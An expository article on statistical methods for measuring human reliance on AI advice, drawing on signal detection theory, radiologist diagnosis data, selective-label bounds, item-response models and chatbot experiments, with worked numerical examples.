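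Neither change lets the editor tell Ana from Ben, because both start half a unit short of their thresholds. To distinguish them, he needs a graded response. If he asks how likely they think the AI's answer is to be correct, Ana's reports should centre on 50% and Ben's on 62%, assuming they use the scale in the same way.

Once the editor knows which answers were right, the editor can work out what people should have believed. On her first hundred claims, Ana had a d′ of 0.67 and a c of 0.34, and the AI was right in 18 of the 30 disagreements. An impression just strong enough to make her switch multiplies the odds that the AI is right by e^(0.67 × 0.34) ≈ 1.26, which raises them from 1.5 to about 1.9, or 65%. Ana's choices therefore fit someone who knows how often the AI is right in disagreements and wants to be 65% sure of its answer before switching. They fit equally well someone who needs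 to be only 50% sure but thinks the AI is right in just 44% of disagreements. The editor can infer her threshold from the outcomes only by assuming that her beliefs are accurate.

### Noisy evidence or a noisy threshold

Cara's s of 2, like the noise in confidence ratings, could come from her evidence or from her threshold. If her impressions vary with a standard deviation of σ_e and her threshold varies independently with a standard deviation of σ_τ, then

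s² = σ_e² + σ_τ².

The source matters to her editor because a written rule about when to follow the AI might make her threshold more consistent but would not make her impressions clearer.

Some findings suggest that noise also enters after people have seen what they are judging. If only the evidence were noisy, with the same spread for both kinds of case, moving the threshold would change the hit and false alarm rates but not d′. In the experiment with squares of dots, Zheng and colleagues found that d′ was lower with a threshold biased towards one side than with a neutral one, significantly so in nine of ten comparisons. Unequal spreads can't easily explain this, since they would lower d′ on one side and raise it on the other. But occasional lapses of attention could, because random answers reduce d′ most when one answer is rare. The comparison also detects only the extra noise that comes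 with a biased threshold, so it can't show how much a neutral threshold varies.

There is also reason to expect thresholds to move. *Categorical Judgment with a Variable Decision Rule* (2016) cites a theory that attributes sequential dependencies, the tendency of one answer to depend on earlier ones, to shifts in the criterion. Ana might demand more of the AI just after following it into a mistake. But she might also look at the next claim differently, which would change the evidence.

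However, noisy thresholds can produce impossible predictions. Suppose Cara rates her confidence as low, medium or high. The boundary between "low" and "medium" is fixed at 0, while the boundary between "medium" and "high" averages 0.5 and varies with a standard deviation of 2. If her evidence averages −2 with a standard deviation of 1, it has a 98% chance of falling below the first boundary but only an 87% chance of falling below the second. Subtracting the first probability from the second would give a −11% chance that she says "medium", because the second boundary sometimes drops below the first.

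This calculation is based on a model called the law of categorical judgment. Psychologists have published a corrected version, and others have extended the correction. Any such correction needs a rule that keeps the boundaries in order, and the estimate of threshold noise depends partly on that rule. A model with fixed boundaries doesn't need the rule, but it treats any real movement of the threshold as noise in the evidence.

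Experiments can help by changing one source of noise at a time. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* reports six experiments in which people judged whether eight striped patches were tilted clockwise or anticlockwise on average. Lowering the contrast made each patch harder to see, which adds noise when people take in the evidence. Making the tilts more varied left each patch equally visible but made the average harder to work out, which adds noise when people combine the evidence. A model with a single s doesn't separate these two kinds of noise. The paper attributes people's poor inferences to blindness to noise. Someone who doesn't know how noisy her impressions are has no reason to adjust her threshold to account for that noise.

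An experiment on advice could use the same approach by blurring Ana's photograph in some cases and giving her several conflicting documents in others. If the two changes made her decisions equally erratic but only the blurring made her more willing to follow the AI, she would probably be unaware of the noise that comes from combining evidence.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) tried to separate ability from thresholds in hospital records. They studied 3,199 radiologists who read 4.7 million chest X-rays for emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration between 1999 and 2015. The radiologists were not using AI advice, but the problem is the same. If one radiologist diagnoses pneumonia more often than another, she may have a lower threshold or be worse at reading X-rays.

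The study relies on quasi-random assignment. An X-ray usually went to whichever radiologist was on call, so the choice of radiologist was largely random among patients who came to the same place at similar times, and radiologists should have had similar patients. The researchers compared each radiologist's diagnosis rate (the share of all her patients who were diagnosed with pneumonia) with her miss rate (the share of all her patients who went home without that diagnosis but received it on a later visit within ten days).

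Radiologists who diagnosed more cases also missed more. For every 100 extra diagnoses that resulted from assigning patients to different radiologists, there were about 29 extra misses. If the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer cases or the same number.

An invented example shows why thresholds alone can't explain this. Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, of whom 51 have pneumonia.

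| | Diagnosed | Missed | Sick patients diagnosed | Healthy patients diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Ito | 90 | 5 | 46 of 51 (90%) | 44 of 949 (5%) |
| Dr Lund | 120 | 15 | 36 of 51 (71%) | 84 of 949 (9%) |

The last two columns give each doctor's position on a graph of the share of sick patients diagnosed against the share of healthy patients diagnosed. As a radiologist lowers her threshold, both shares rise, and she moves along her receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If Dr Ito lowered her threshold until she had diagnosed 120 patients, she would catch at least the 46 cases she catches now. No threshold would give her Dr Lund's results, so Dr Lund must be on a lower curve. This conclusion doesn't depend on how many patients were really sick. If the number were 70, Dr Ito would have caught 65 of them and Dr Lund 55.

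The main threat to the argument is that some radiologists may have had sicker patients. In the full data, radiologists who diagnosed more did have patients whose age, medical history and other characteristics predicted more misses, but these characteristics predicted only a third of the actual increase. In 44 of the 104 hospital units, where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists, the predicted increase almost disappeared, while the actual increase was slightly larger than in the full data. Another concern is that a miss counts only if the patient returns to a veterans' facility and someone there recognises the disease. The findings held among patients who relied heavily on these facilities, and when the researchers counted only misses that led to a hospital admission.

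Chan and colleagues define "skill" broadly. One radiologist is less skilled than another if her information is equivalent to her colleague's with random noise added. A radiologist whose threshold varies erratically from patient to patient fits that description, so the study counts her as less skilled. Skill also includes effort and how well a radiologist communicates with the doctor who decides on treatment.

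### From rankings to numbers

To estimate each radiologist's skill and threshold, Chan and colleagues added assumptions about how the evidence is distributed. In their model, the severity of a patient's condition follows a bell curve, and the patient has pneumonia if severity exceeds a certain level. The radiologist sees a signal that also follows a bell curve, and her skill is the correlation between that signal and severity. She knows her own skill and chooses the best threshold given how much worse she considers a missed case than a false alarm.

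The average correlation was 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists treated a missed case as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, so they should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds 1/7.71, or 13%. A radiologist with a noisier signal reaches that probability for more patients. By the model's formula, if 5.1% of patients have pneumonia and two radiologists both weigh the mistakes this way, the one with a correlation of 0.76 should diagnose 11.8% of patients and the one with a correlation of 0.93 should diagnose 9.5%.

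Chan and colleagues then simulated what would happen if everyone had average skill. Variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and variation in miss rates by 78%. When they instead had everyone weigh missed diagnoses against false alarms in the same way, variation in diagnosis rates fell by 29%, and variation in miss rates did not change significantly. The percentages need not add up to 100, because people still differ in how they weigh errors in the first simulation and in skill in the second.

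In the original version of the study, from November 2019, Chan and colleagues attributed 44% of the variation in decisions to skill, rather than 39%. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in May 2022. *Missed diagnoses*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where two of the researchers are fellows, gives 39% and 78%, so the later estimates are also the published ones.

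The data alone establish less than these numbers suggest. Each radiologist provides a single point on the graph, and many differently shaped curves could pass through it. The assumption of bell curves selects one of them, and its slope at that point reveals how the radiologist weighs the two mistakes. In the September 2021 version, Chan and colleagues changed their description of skill and preferences from "identified" to "partially identified". Without an assumed shape, they can only rank some pairs of radiologists:

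- If one diagnoses more and also misses more, she is less skilled.
- If one diagnoses more and her misses fall by more than her diagnoses rise, she is more skilled.
- If one diagnoses more and her misses fall by less than that, either could be more skilled, or they could be equal.

For example, a colleague who diagnosed 92 patients and missed one would be more skilled than Dr Ito, because two extra diagnoses could not by themselves prevent four misses. But a colleague who diagnosed 120 and missed two might be equally skilled and have a lower threshold. Both comparisons assume that the doctors can be ranked by skill, which might not be true if one is better at recognising disease and the other at recognising health.

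The full model also can't show why a radiologist's threshold is unusual because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a radiologist who is wrong about her own skill can choose the same threshold as one who weighs the mistakes differently. Ana's example has the same problem, except that the mistaken belief there is about the AI.

Choosing the wrong explanation could lead to a harmful policy. In the researchers' simulations, making every radiologist use the same threshold did more harm than good, because it stopped less skilled radiologists from being more cautious. Assuming two radiologists' errors were independent, combining their signals closed 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis.

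### Outcomes that nobody sees

Chan and colleagues knew which patients had gone home with pneumonia, but not which diagnosed patients really had it, because antibiotics often make it impossible to tell afterwards. This is the problem of selective labels, in which a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives the examples of a defendant who stays in jail, a rejected loan applicant and a job candidate who isn't hired.

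The problem can make it hard to tell how well someone uses advice. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia in 100 patients and an AI contradicts her each time. She accepts the AI's answer for 60 patients and sends them home. Six return with pneumonia. She treats the other 40 and never learns whether the AI was right about them.

| Treated patients about whom the AI was right | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted |
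|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 57% | 100% |
| 36 | 60% | 60% |
| None | 100% | 13% |

The same records could come from a doctor who is excellent at judging advice or from one who rejects it only when it is right. Records from more patients would not narrow these ranges.

One way to get a single answer is to assume that labels are missing at random, meaning that patients with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to be ill whether or not anyone sees their outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that this assumption is enough to determine which trade-offs between fairness and accuracy an algorithm could achieve. But using it to measure reliance is circular, because it implies that the doctor cannot recognise bad advice from signs that are not in the records. That ability may be the main reason for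 having her check the advice. In the example, the AI was right about 90% of the patients she sent home. If it was also right about 90% of those she treated, the middle row of the table applies, and her d′ is zero.

The alternative is to report bounds, the highest and lowest values that the data allow. Chan and colleagues calculated them for the share of patients with pneumonia. A radiologist who misses 5 sick patients in 1,000 and diagnoses 90 with pneumonia could have had anywhere from 5 sick patients, if all her diagnoses were wrong, to 95, if all were right. If patients are randomly assigned, the true share must lie within every radiologist's range. The researchers combined these ranges for groups of radiologists and narrowed the share to between 1.5% and 7.3%. Their estimate of 5.1% comes from the model with bell curves.

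Differences between decision-makers can narrow the answer further. Suppose a bank assigns suspicious payments to reviewers at random. One reviewer releases 90% of them, and 1% of all the payments she reviews are frauds that she released. Another releases 80%, and the figure is 0.5%. The first reviewer releases an extra 10% of payments and an extra half a percentage point of fraud, so about 5% of those extra payments are fraudulent. Chen and colleagues show that 5% would also be the share of fraud among all the suspicious payments if how much a decision depends on the reviewer were unrelated to the chance of fraud. As they acknowledge, this is a strong condition, because reviewers may disagree mostly about borderline payments. When it fails, they derive bounds on that share instead.

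For the pneumonia data, the same calculation would put the share of patients with pneumonia at an impossible minus 29%, because radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia in fewer patients also missed fewer cases. The formula is based on the assumption that a radiologist who sends more patients home will send home more sick ones, but she may not if she is also better at telling who is sick.

Wide bounds can still be enough for a decision. Liu and colleagues consider an algorithm already in use whose errors are only partly visible. Fairness here means similar rates of positive decisions in two groups. If the available data show that the algorithm does not offer the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness, they can construct a replacement without knowing exactly how inaccurate the old one was. The replacement is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes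 are.

Another response is to collect some of the missing outcomes. If the doctor gave a definitive test to 20 of the 40 treated patients, chosen at random, and found that the AI had been right about five, the best estimate would be that it was right about ten of the 40. On that estimate, she would have accepted 84% of correct advice and 17% of incorrect advice. Even without extrapolating to the untested patients, her hit rate must lie between 68 and 92%, and her false alarm rate between 15 and 29%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) develops a method for choosing which outcomes to reveal in order to bound a predictive model's average loss in the worst cases. The method ranks outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost.

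### Advice that changes the threshold

The methods so far assume that a person has a threshold before seeing the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, consider what happens if the advice changes that threshold. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation may face an audit or public anger if the defendant commits a crime, whereas she could defend the same mistake more easily if the algorithm had agreed with her. She might also blame herself more, because she may treat the recommendation as her reference point and people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains.

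Let J be the judge's loss from jailing someone harmless and R her loss from releasing someone who goes on to offend. If she makes the mistake against the algorithm's recommendation, she loses an extra j for wrongly jailing or r for wrongly releasing. The table shows how likely an offence must be before she prefers jail, with J = 1, R = 4, j = 1 and r = 5.

| Algorithm's recommendation | Threshold for jail | In the example |
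|---|---|---|
| None | J / (J + R) | 20% |
| Jail | J / (J + R + r) | 10% |
| Release | (J + j) / (J + R + j) | 33% |

The judge follows the algorithm more than its information justifies, even if she understands perfectly how accurate it is. Lowering her threshold from 20% to 10% has the same effect on her decision as multiplying the odds of an offence by 2.25. An observer who assumed her threshold was still 20% would think she overestimated the algorithm and showed automation bias, although her beliefs were correct. In the formula at the start, the advice changes both m and τ, and comparing her decisions with and without the advice shows only the combined effect.

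How much harm this does varies by case. McLaughlin and Spiess describe a simple one in which the judge and the algorithm each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will offend if the two add up to at least 1. Suppose the algorithm recommends jail when its number is above 0.5. With the costs above, the judge's average loss is 0.40 without advice and 0.20 if she uses the advice perfectly. If the advice also changes her thresholds, she follows it too often, agreeing with it 81% of the time instead of 75%, but her average loss rises only to about 0.22, still far below the 0.40 without advice.

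The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often advice changes people's thresholds. It cites Albright's 2023 study of bail decisions, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

Researchers could look for the effect by asking judges how likely an offence is as well as what they would do. If only the consequences of mistakes have changed for the judges, their stated probabilities should respond correctly to the advice while their decisions respond too strongly. But penalties for mistakes also influenced the confidence that people reported in the experiments with lines, so stated probabilities may not measure only belief. A better test would randomly exempt some judges from review when they overrule the algorithm. The algorithm would be equally accurate for everyone, so if the exempt judges overruled it more often, fear of consequences would be part of the reason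 the other judges follow it.

If advice does change thresholds, making the advice more accurate will not remove the distortion. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest recommending jail less often when judges are especially afraid to overrule that recommendation, or giving no recommendation when the algorithm is unsure. The judge can then infer from the missing recommendation that the case is borderline, and her threshold stays at 20%. When the algorithm gives a numerical risk score instead of a recommendation, withholding the score loses some information, but it can still improve decisions if the judge would otherwise treat a weak score as an instruction.

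## Estimating reliance when the unaided answer is never seen

Under the concurrent procedure, a judge sees the algorithm's recommendation from the start. If her decision matches it, an observer can't tell whether the recommendation made any difference.

Researchers often count every match between a person's decision and the AI's as reliance. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an experiment on predicting incomes and rearrests, over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that participants' own decisions matched. On a two-option task like this, someone who is right half the time without help could have an over-reliance score of about 50% without looking at the AI's answers. Researchers can still use the measure to test whether one randomly assigned group relies on the AI more than another, but not to determine how much either group relies on it.

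### From agreement to a switching probability

Suppose Ana would be right about half the claims of a certain kind if she worked alone. She sees the AI's answers together with the claims, and on the claims where the AI is right, 80% of her final answers are right. She would have got 50% right anyway, so the other 30 points must come from the half that she would have got wrong. If α is the probability that she switches when she would otherwise have disagreed with the AI, then

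0.5 + 0.5α = 0.8, so α = 0.6.

More generally, if p is her chance of being right alone and y is her chance of being right when the AI is right,

α = (y − p) / (1 − p).

The AI therefore corrected 60% of the mistakes Ana would have made, but it was responsible for only 37.5% of the answers on which they agreed (30 of every 80). *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) calls these the forward and backward persuasion rates. Ana's editor needs the forward rate to judge how easily the AI changes Ana's mind, and the backward rate to judge how much of Ana's agreement with the AI was caused by its advice.

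We can't tell from either rate how she reached her answers. *When not to help* (2025), which concerns when an AI should withhold advice, models a person as either adhering to the advice or ignoring it and deciding alone. If Ana copied the AI's answer 60% of the time without reading the claim and judged the rest herself, she would be right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the time. An α of 0.6 is consistent with both someone who considers every disagreement carefully and someone who doesn't read most of the claims.

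### Predicting the unseen answer

The calculation depends on p, which Tejeda and colleagues estimate from trials without the AI. They use an item-response model, a tool from educational testing that separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The chance p that a person is right about an item is given by

ln[p / (1 − p)] = s × a − d,

where a is the person's ability, d is the item's difficulty, and s is how sharply the item separates more able people from less able ones. If a, s and d are all 1, the log-odds are 0 and p is 50%. A colleague with an ability of 2 would have a 73% chance on the same item.

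The researchers can therefore do without Ana's unaided answer to an item if they have her unaided answers to other items, which show her ability, and other people's unaided answers to that item, which show its difficulty.

They also need to predict which wrong answer she would give, because she might make the same mistake as the AI on her own. With L possible labels, the model gives each wrong label the same probability, q = (1 − p) / (L − 1). Ana keeps her answer if it matches the AI's and otherwise switches with probability α. The last column of the table uses L = 16, p = 0.5 and α = 0.6.

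| AI's answer | Ana's final answer | Probability | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | p + (1 − p)α | 80% |
| Right | Wrong | (1 − p)(1 − α) | 20% |
| Wrong | The AI's wrong label | q + (1 − q)α | 61% |
| Wrong | Right | p(1 − α) | 20% |
| Wrong | Another wrong label | (L − 2)q(1 − α) | 19% |

The probability of each final answer is the sum of the probabilities of the ways Ana could have reached it, so the analyst doesn't need to know which one she took. With enough final answers, the analyst can find the α that makes them most likely.

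### Twelve switching probabilities for each person

People switch more readily in some cases than in others, so one α per person is not enough. Tejeda and colleagues used twelve values of α for each participant, one for every combination of three levels of the person's confidence (low, medium and high) and four levels of the AI's. They predicted the person's confidence with the ordered probit model described earlier, because a rating given after seeing the advice may already reflect it.

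Each participant answered 192 questions with the AI's help, an average of 16 for each combination, and only potential disagreements provide information about switching. The researchers therefore used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates individuals and the group together. It treats each person's switching probabilities, in log-odds, as draws from a bell curve around the group's average. The more data a person provides, the more their estimate depends on that data rather than on the group's average.

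For example, suppose the group switches half the time and this average counts for as much as ten observations. Someone who switched in all three of her disagreements would get an estimate of (3 + 5) / (3 + 10) = 62%, not 100%. Someone who switched in all 60 of her disagreements would get 93%. In the actual model, the weight given to the group average depends on how much people differ, which is estimated from the data.

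The researchers fitted the model in two stages. They first used the unaided trials to estimate ability, difficulty and the use of the confidence scale, then the aided trials to estimate switching. In the second stage, they treated the most likely level of confidence on each trial as if the person had reported it. This level will often be wrong, which probably makes switching look less sensitive to confidence than it is.

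They write that they did the same with the most likely unaided answer. Taken literally, this would cause trouble, because in this model the most likely answer is the right label whenever p is above 1/16. The formulas in the table avoid the problem by averaging over every answer the person might have given.

### Testing the model on distorted photographs

Tejeda and colleagues tested the method with the 16-category image task described earlier, using 256 photographs with eight levels of distortion. Sixty people saw the AI's answer immediately, in blocks of 48 images that alternated with blocks of 16 images without the AI. Another 75 people answered alone first and then saw the AI's answer. Each participant worked with one of three AIs and received feedback after every image, but had no advance information about the AI's accuracy. The AI displayed all 16 categories and shaded each according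 to its probability.

| AI | Accuracy compared with people alone | People's accuracy when advice came at once | People's accuracy when advice came after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lower | 57% | 56% |
| B | Similar | 62% | 61% |
| C | Higher | 68% | 65% |

The researchers then compared the switching probabilities inferred for the concurrent group with the switches they observed in the sequential group. The numbers differed somewhat, but in both groups people were more likely to switch when the AI was confident, when they were not, and when the AI was more accurate overall.

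This is good evidence that the method finds real patterns, but the order of the inferred results across the three confidence levels is partly built in. Participants seldom reported medium confidence, so the researchers forced the model's group averages to follow that order. The evidence for the order therefore comes from the sequential group. To test the numerical estimates more strictly, a researcher could set aside the first answers in a sequential experiment, estimate switching from the final answers and some separate unaided trials, and then check the estimates against the first answers.

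When predicting answers on trials left out of the fitting, the model reproduced the main trends but somewhat underestimated how much the AI helped. This may be because people used the shading in ways the model doesn't allow. Someone torn between "dog" and "cat" might choose whichever the AI had shaded more darkly, even if the AI's first choice was "bear".

The two procedures gave similar results in this task but may not do so elsewhere. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who saw the AI's advice later, and only in some cases, relied less on wrong advice but also disregarded correct advice more often.

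### What the 97th percentile means

Tejeda and colleagues also assessed how good people's strategies were by comparing them with random ones. They generated strategies with twelve switching probabilities, each drawn from between 0 and 1, and calculated how accurate people would have been with each strategy. The average participant's strategy ranked at the 97th percentile with AI A, the 87th with B and the 92nd with C. Most individuals also ranked high, although a few used poor strategies.

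A strategy can outrank most random strategies and still be far from the best. The best strategy always switches in some combinations of confidence and never in others, and a strategy with twelve random switching probabilities, one for each combination, almost never comes close to that. If all twelve combinations affect accuracy equally, the average random strategy is 50% of the way from the worst possible accuracy to the best, the 87th percentile is 59% of the way, and the 97th is 66%.

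Someone could even rank high while ignoring confidence. If switching is the better choice in nine of the twelve combinations, a person who always switches would beat 99.9% of random strategies. With AIs B and C, people were about as accurate as the AI alone, so they might have done as well by copying it.

The result for AI A is more impressive because people improved with its help even though it was less accurate than they were. Copying it every time would have made them worse, so they must have followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

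### When the estimate of unaided accuracy is wrong

An error in p carries over into α. Suppose Ana answers two-option questions, is right half the time on her own, and switches to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements, whether the AI is right or wrong. Her final answer will be right 80% of the time when the AI is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. The table shows what an analyst would conclude from those results with different estimates of her unaided accuracy.

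| Assumed accuracy alone | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 67% | 50% | 0.43 |
| 50% (true) | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | 67% | −0.43 |
| 70% | 33% | 71% | −1.00 |

An analyst who underestimates Ana's ability credits the AI with right answers she would have reached on her own, so Ana appears good at judging advice. If the analyst overestimates her ability, Ana appears to prefer bad advice to good. An error of ten points is enough to produce a d′ of 0.43, as large as the pooled figure for the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues analysed.

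Such errors are likely for a single item. In the concurrent experiment, a median of 15 people saw each image without the AI. If about half of them were right, the standard error of the estimated accuracy for that image is 13 percentage points. Random errors like this mostly cancel out over 256 images, but systematic ones do not.

Using a person's average accuracy for every case would bias estimates of reliance, because the same cases tend to be hard for people and AIs. Without advice, Ana was right on 72% of her first hundred claims, but this was 77% when the AI was right and 55% when it was wrong. An analyst who saw only her final answers and assumed 72% throughout would estimate that she accepted 59% of correct advice and 43% of incorrect advice. The true figures were 50% and 25%, so her d′ would appear to be 0.39 instead of 0.67. The item-response model avoids this error by estimating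 the difficulty of each case.

### Are the unaided trials comparable?

In the photograph experiment, each person saw a random selection of the images without the AI, in blocks spread over the session. Few workplaces allow this comparison. If radiologists read scans without the AI only when a case looks simple, their unaided record will overstate how well they would do alone on the other cases. An analyst would then conclude that the radiologists reject good advice and accept bad advice.

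People's abilities can also change between the two kinds of trial. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with an AI, then alone again. Its statistical model uses accuracy and response times to infer each person's ability before and after using the AI, and allows that ability to rise or fall. A researcher estimating switching could take similar measurements at the start and end of a session and check that her estimate doesn't depend on which measurement she uses.

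Even with equal ability, people may try less hard when they know that advice is available. Suppose Ana would be right 50% of the time on an unaided trial, but her own judgement is right only 40% of the time when the AI's answer is on the screen. Suppose also that she switches to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements, whether or not the AI is right. An analyst who assumes that her own judgement is still right 50% of the time will estimate that she accepts 52% of correct advice and 68% of incorrect advice. She would seem to prefer incorrect advice, when in fact she had only put less effort into her own judgement. Unaided trials can't reveal this problem, because her effort returns to normal when the advice is removed.

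*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people became less willing to admit ignorance when they had AI advice, even though the researchers had chosen questions that the AI almost always got wrong. So what people do without advice is not always what they would have done just before taking it. The experiment didn't test an AI that is usually right, and the effect may be different with one.

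### Mistakes that people and the AI share

The model assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong labels, but people are more likely to mistake a distorted picture of a dog for a bear than for a bicycle. Suppose that 50% of people would correctly label such a picture "dog" without help, 40% would label it "bear", and the AI says "bear". If people switch to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements, 58% of final answers will be "bear". Under the model, only 3% of people would say "bear" unaided, so fitting the 58% would require a switching rate α of 0.57, nearly twice the true value.

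In this example, the right answers that people keep are a better guide to reliance. Without advice, 50% would say "dog", and with advice 35% do, so 30% of those who would have been right switched. This calculation doesn't depend on how the wrong answers are distributed, but it covers only people who would have been right. Tejeda and colleagues fitted the model to all the answers together, so its estimate here would probably fall between 0.30 and 0.57. They suggest extending the model to account for people's preference for certain labels.

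Questions with two options don't have this problem, because there is only one possible wrong answer. But people and the AI agree by chance much more often on these questions, so each agreement is weaker evidence that the person followed the advice.

### A strategy that doesn't stay fixed

Tejeda and colleagues' model keeps each person's twelve probabilities fixed from the first image to the last, although participants were learning about the AI from feedback throughout. If Ana switches in 30% of disagreements during the first half of a session and 90% during the second, the model's estimate will be close to 60%, which is wrong for both halves. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest modelling how the strategy changes from trial to trial.

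Marques Mourato and Boidot (2026), in the conference abstract *Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior*, write that the model's table of switching probabilities needs refinement to make sense of unexpected results. They also report that simpler models can predict people's behaviour. They tested these simpler models on Tejeda and colleagues' data and on data from sonar analysts who classified images as mines or harmless objects with advice from two humans and an AI. The sonar study used the judge-advisor system, which normally records a first answer, so its data may be of little use for testing how well a model can predict answers that nobody saw.

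### Subtracting a control group

A simpler method is to have one group answer with the AI and another without it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers compare only the overall accuracy of people with and without an AI. Suppose 80% of answers are right in the group with a correct AI and 50% are right in the control group. Dividing the 30-point difference by the 50% of control answers that were wrong gives an α of 0.6, as in Ana's example.

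Economists use the same formula to study political messages. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the share of people who take an action after seeing a message, among those who would not have taken it otherwise. They show that the formula gives this rate if exposure is random, everyone complies with it, and the message never dissuades anyone who would have acted without it. For AI advice, the last condition means that the AI never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

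*Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) gives upper and lower limits for when that condition may fail. By these limits, the AI in this example could have corrected between 60% and 100% of the mistakes people would have made. At 100%, it would also have led people to abandon 40% of their right answers. The condition is reasonable if the AI's answer is right, since few people give up a right answer because an AI agrees with it. It fails if the AI is sometimes wrong and the analyst pools all its answers.

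Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, avoided this pooling by secretly instructing a chatbot to be right on some reasoning problems and wrong on others. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that about 46% of answers were right without the AI, 71% with correct advice and 31% with faulty advice. So correct advice fixed about (71 − 46) / 54 = 46% of the answers that would have been wrong, and faulty advice reversed about (46 − 31) / 46 = 33% of those that would have been right. Treating these as a hit rate and a false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.36.

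But participants could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and reportedly did so on a majority of problems. The 46% therefore mixes people who saw the advice and rejected it with people who never asked for it. By Jun and Lee's results, it is only a lower limit on the share of mistakes that the AI would correct if everyone consulted it. The overall figures give a useful upper limit only if people with correct advice available consulted it on more than 71% of problems.

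A control group also can't show which individuals an AI helped, because nobody is in both groups. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) derives a lower limit on the share of people who do better with an AI than either they or the AI would do alone. In a simpler case, if 70% of people with an AI score above some mark and 40% of people without one do, the AI must have helped at least 30% of people reach it. The true share could be much higher if the AI also caused others to fall below the mark.

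The choice between subtraction and the item-response model depends mainly on the data. Subtraction needs no theory of ability or difficulty. If many people answer the same cases in both groups, a researcher can subtract case by case, as Berger and colleagues did for four of their data sets. The item-response model is more useful when each case has few unaided answers or when the goal is to compare individuals. Both methods require that people's own judgements are as good with the AI present as without it.

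### Conversations with language models

In the experiments with photographs, everyone who saw a given image with the same AI received the same advice, but a chatbot's advice depends on what the person asks. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) studied chatbot advice using 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models. In the main study, 650 people answered some questions alone and others with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. On the questions with help, half the participants could chat with the AI immediately and half had to answer alone first. The researchers disabled copying, so all participants had to type their own messages.

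The table shows accuracy for people who could use the AI immediately. The last column applies the control-group formula to those figures.

| Questions | AI | People alone | People with AI | AI alone | Net share of mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 78% | 92% | 99% | 64% |
| High school maths | GPT-4o | 41% | 70% | 85% | 49% |
| Physics | GPT-4o | 55% | 84% | 97% | 64% |
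| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73% | 79% | 72% | 22% |
| Moral scenarios | Llama-3.1-8b | 79% | 72% | 49% | −33% |

The last row gives a negative switching probability, which is impossible. It could be due to chance, but a negative value can also arise when the AI is often wrong, because the formula counts only net gains. The people who answered before seeing the AI's advice provide a check on the formula, because their switches are visible. They corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If such people were right 60% of the time alone, they would be right 75.6% of the time with the AI, and the control-group formula would give a switching probability of 39% instead of 54%.

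Most of those corrections probably came from the AI rather than second thoughts. In a smaller pilot with maths questions, 63 of 66 people's corrections matched the answer the AI had given. Answering first made little difference to accuracy. With GPT-4o, the two groups were within three points of each other in every subject, and with Llama, the people who answered first scored two to six points higher.

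The figures for GPT-4o do not measure how often people accepted its advice. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations where the person ended with a wrong answer even though GPT-4o, tested alone, had answered the question correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o had told the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one, often because the person had left out part of the question or asked a different one. An analyst who assumed that everyone received the AI's usual answer would count all these people as having rejected good advice, although most of them never received it.

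Using the answer that the AI gave in each conversation would fix this, but a person can also influence the AI's answer. If Ana and a chatbot agree at the end of a conversation, she may have led the chatbot to that answer. When people correctly answered questions that an AI almost always got wrong on its own, the AI had given the right answer in nearly half of the conversations. In about 10%, it first gave a wrong answer or none and reached the right one later.

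In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) extended item-response modelling to conversations with an AI, without trying to recover the person's unaided answer. They estimated two abilities for each person, one for solving problems alone and one for solving them with an AI. Their data covered 667 people and two language models. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23, after adjustment for ability and difficulty. Users who were better at working out what another mind knows did better with the AI, but not alone.

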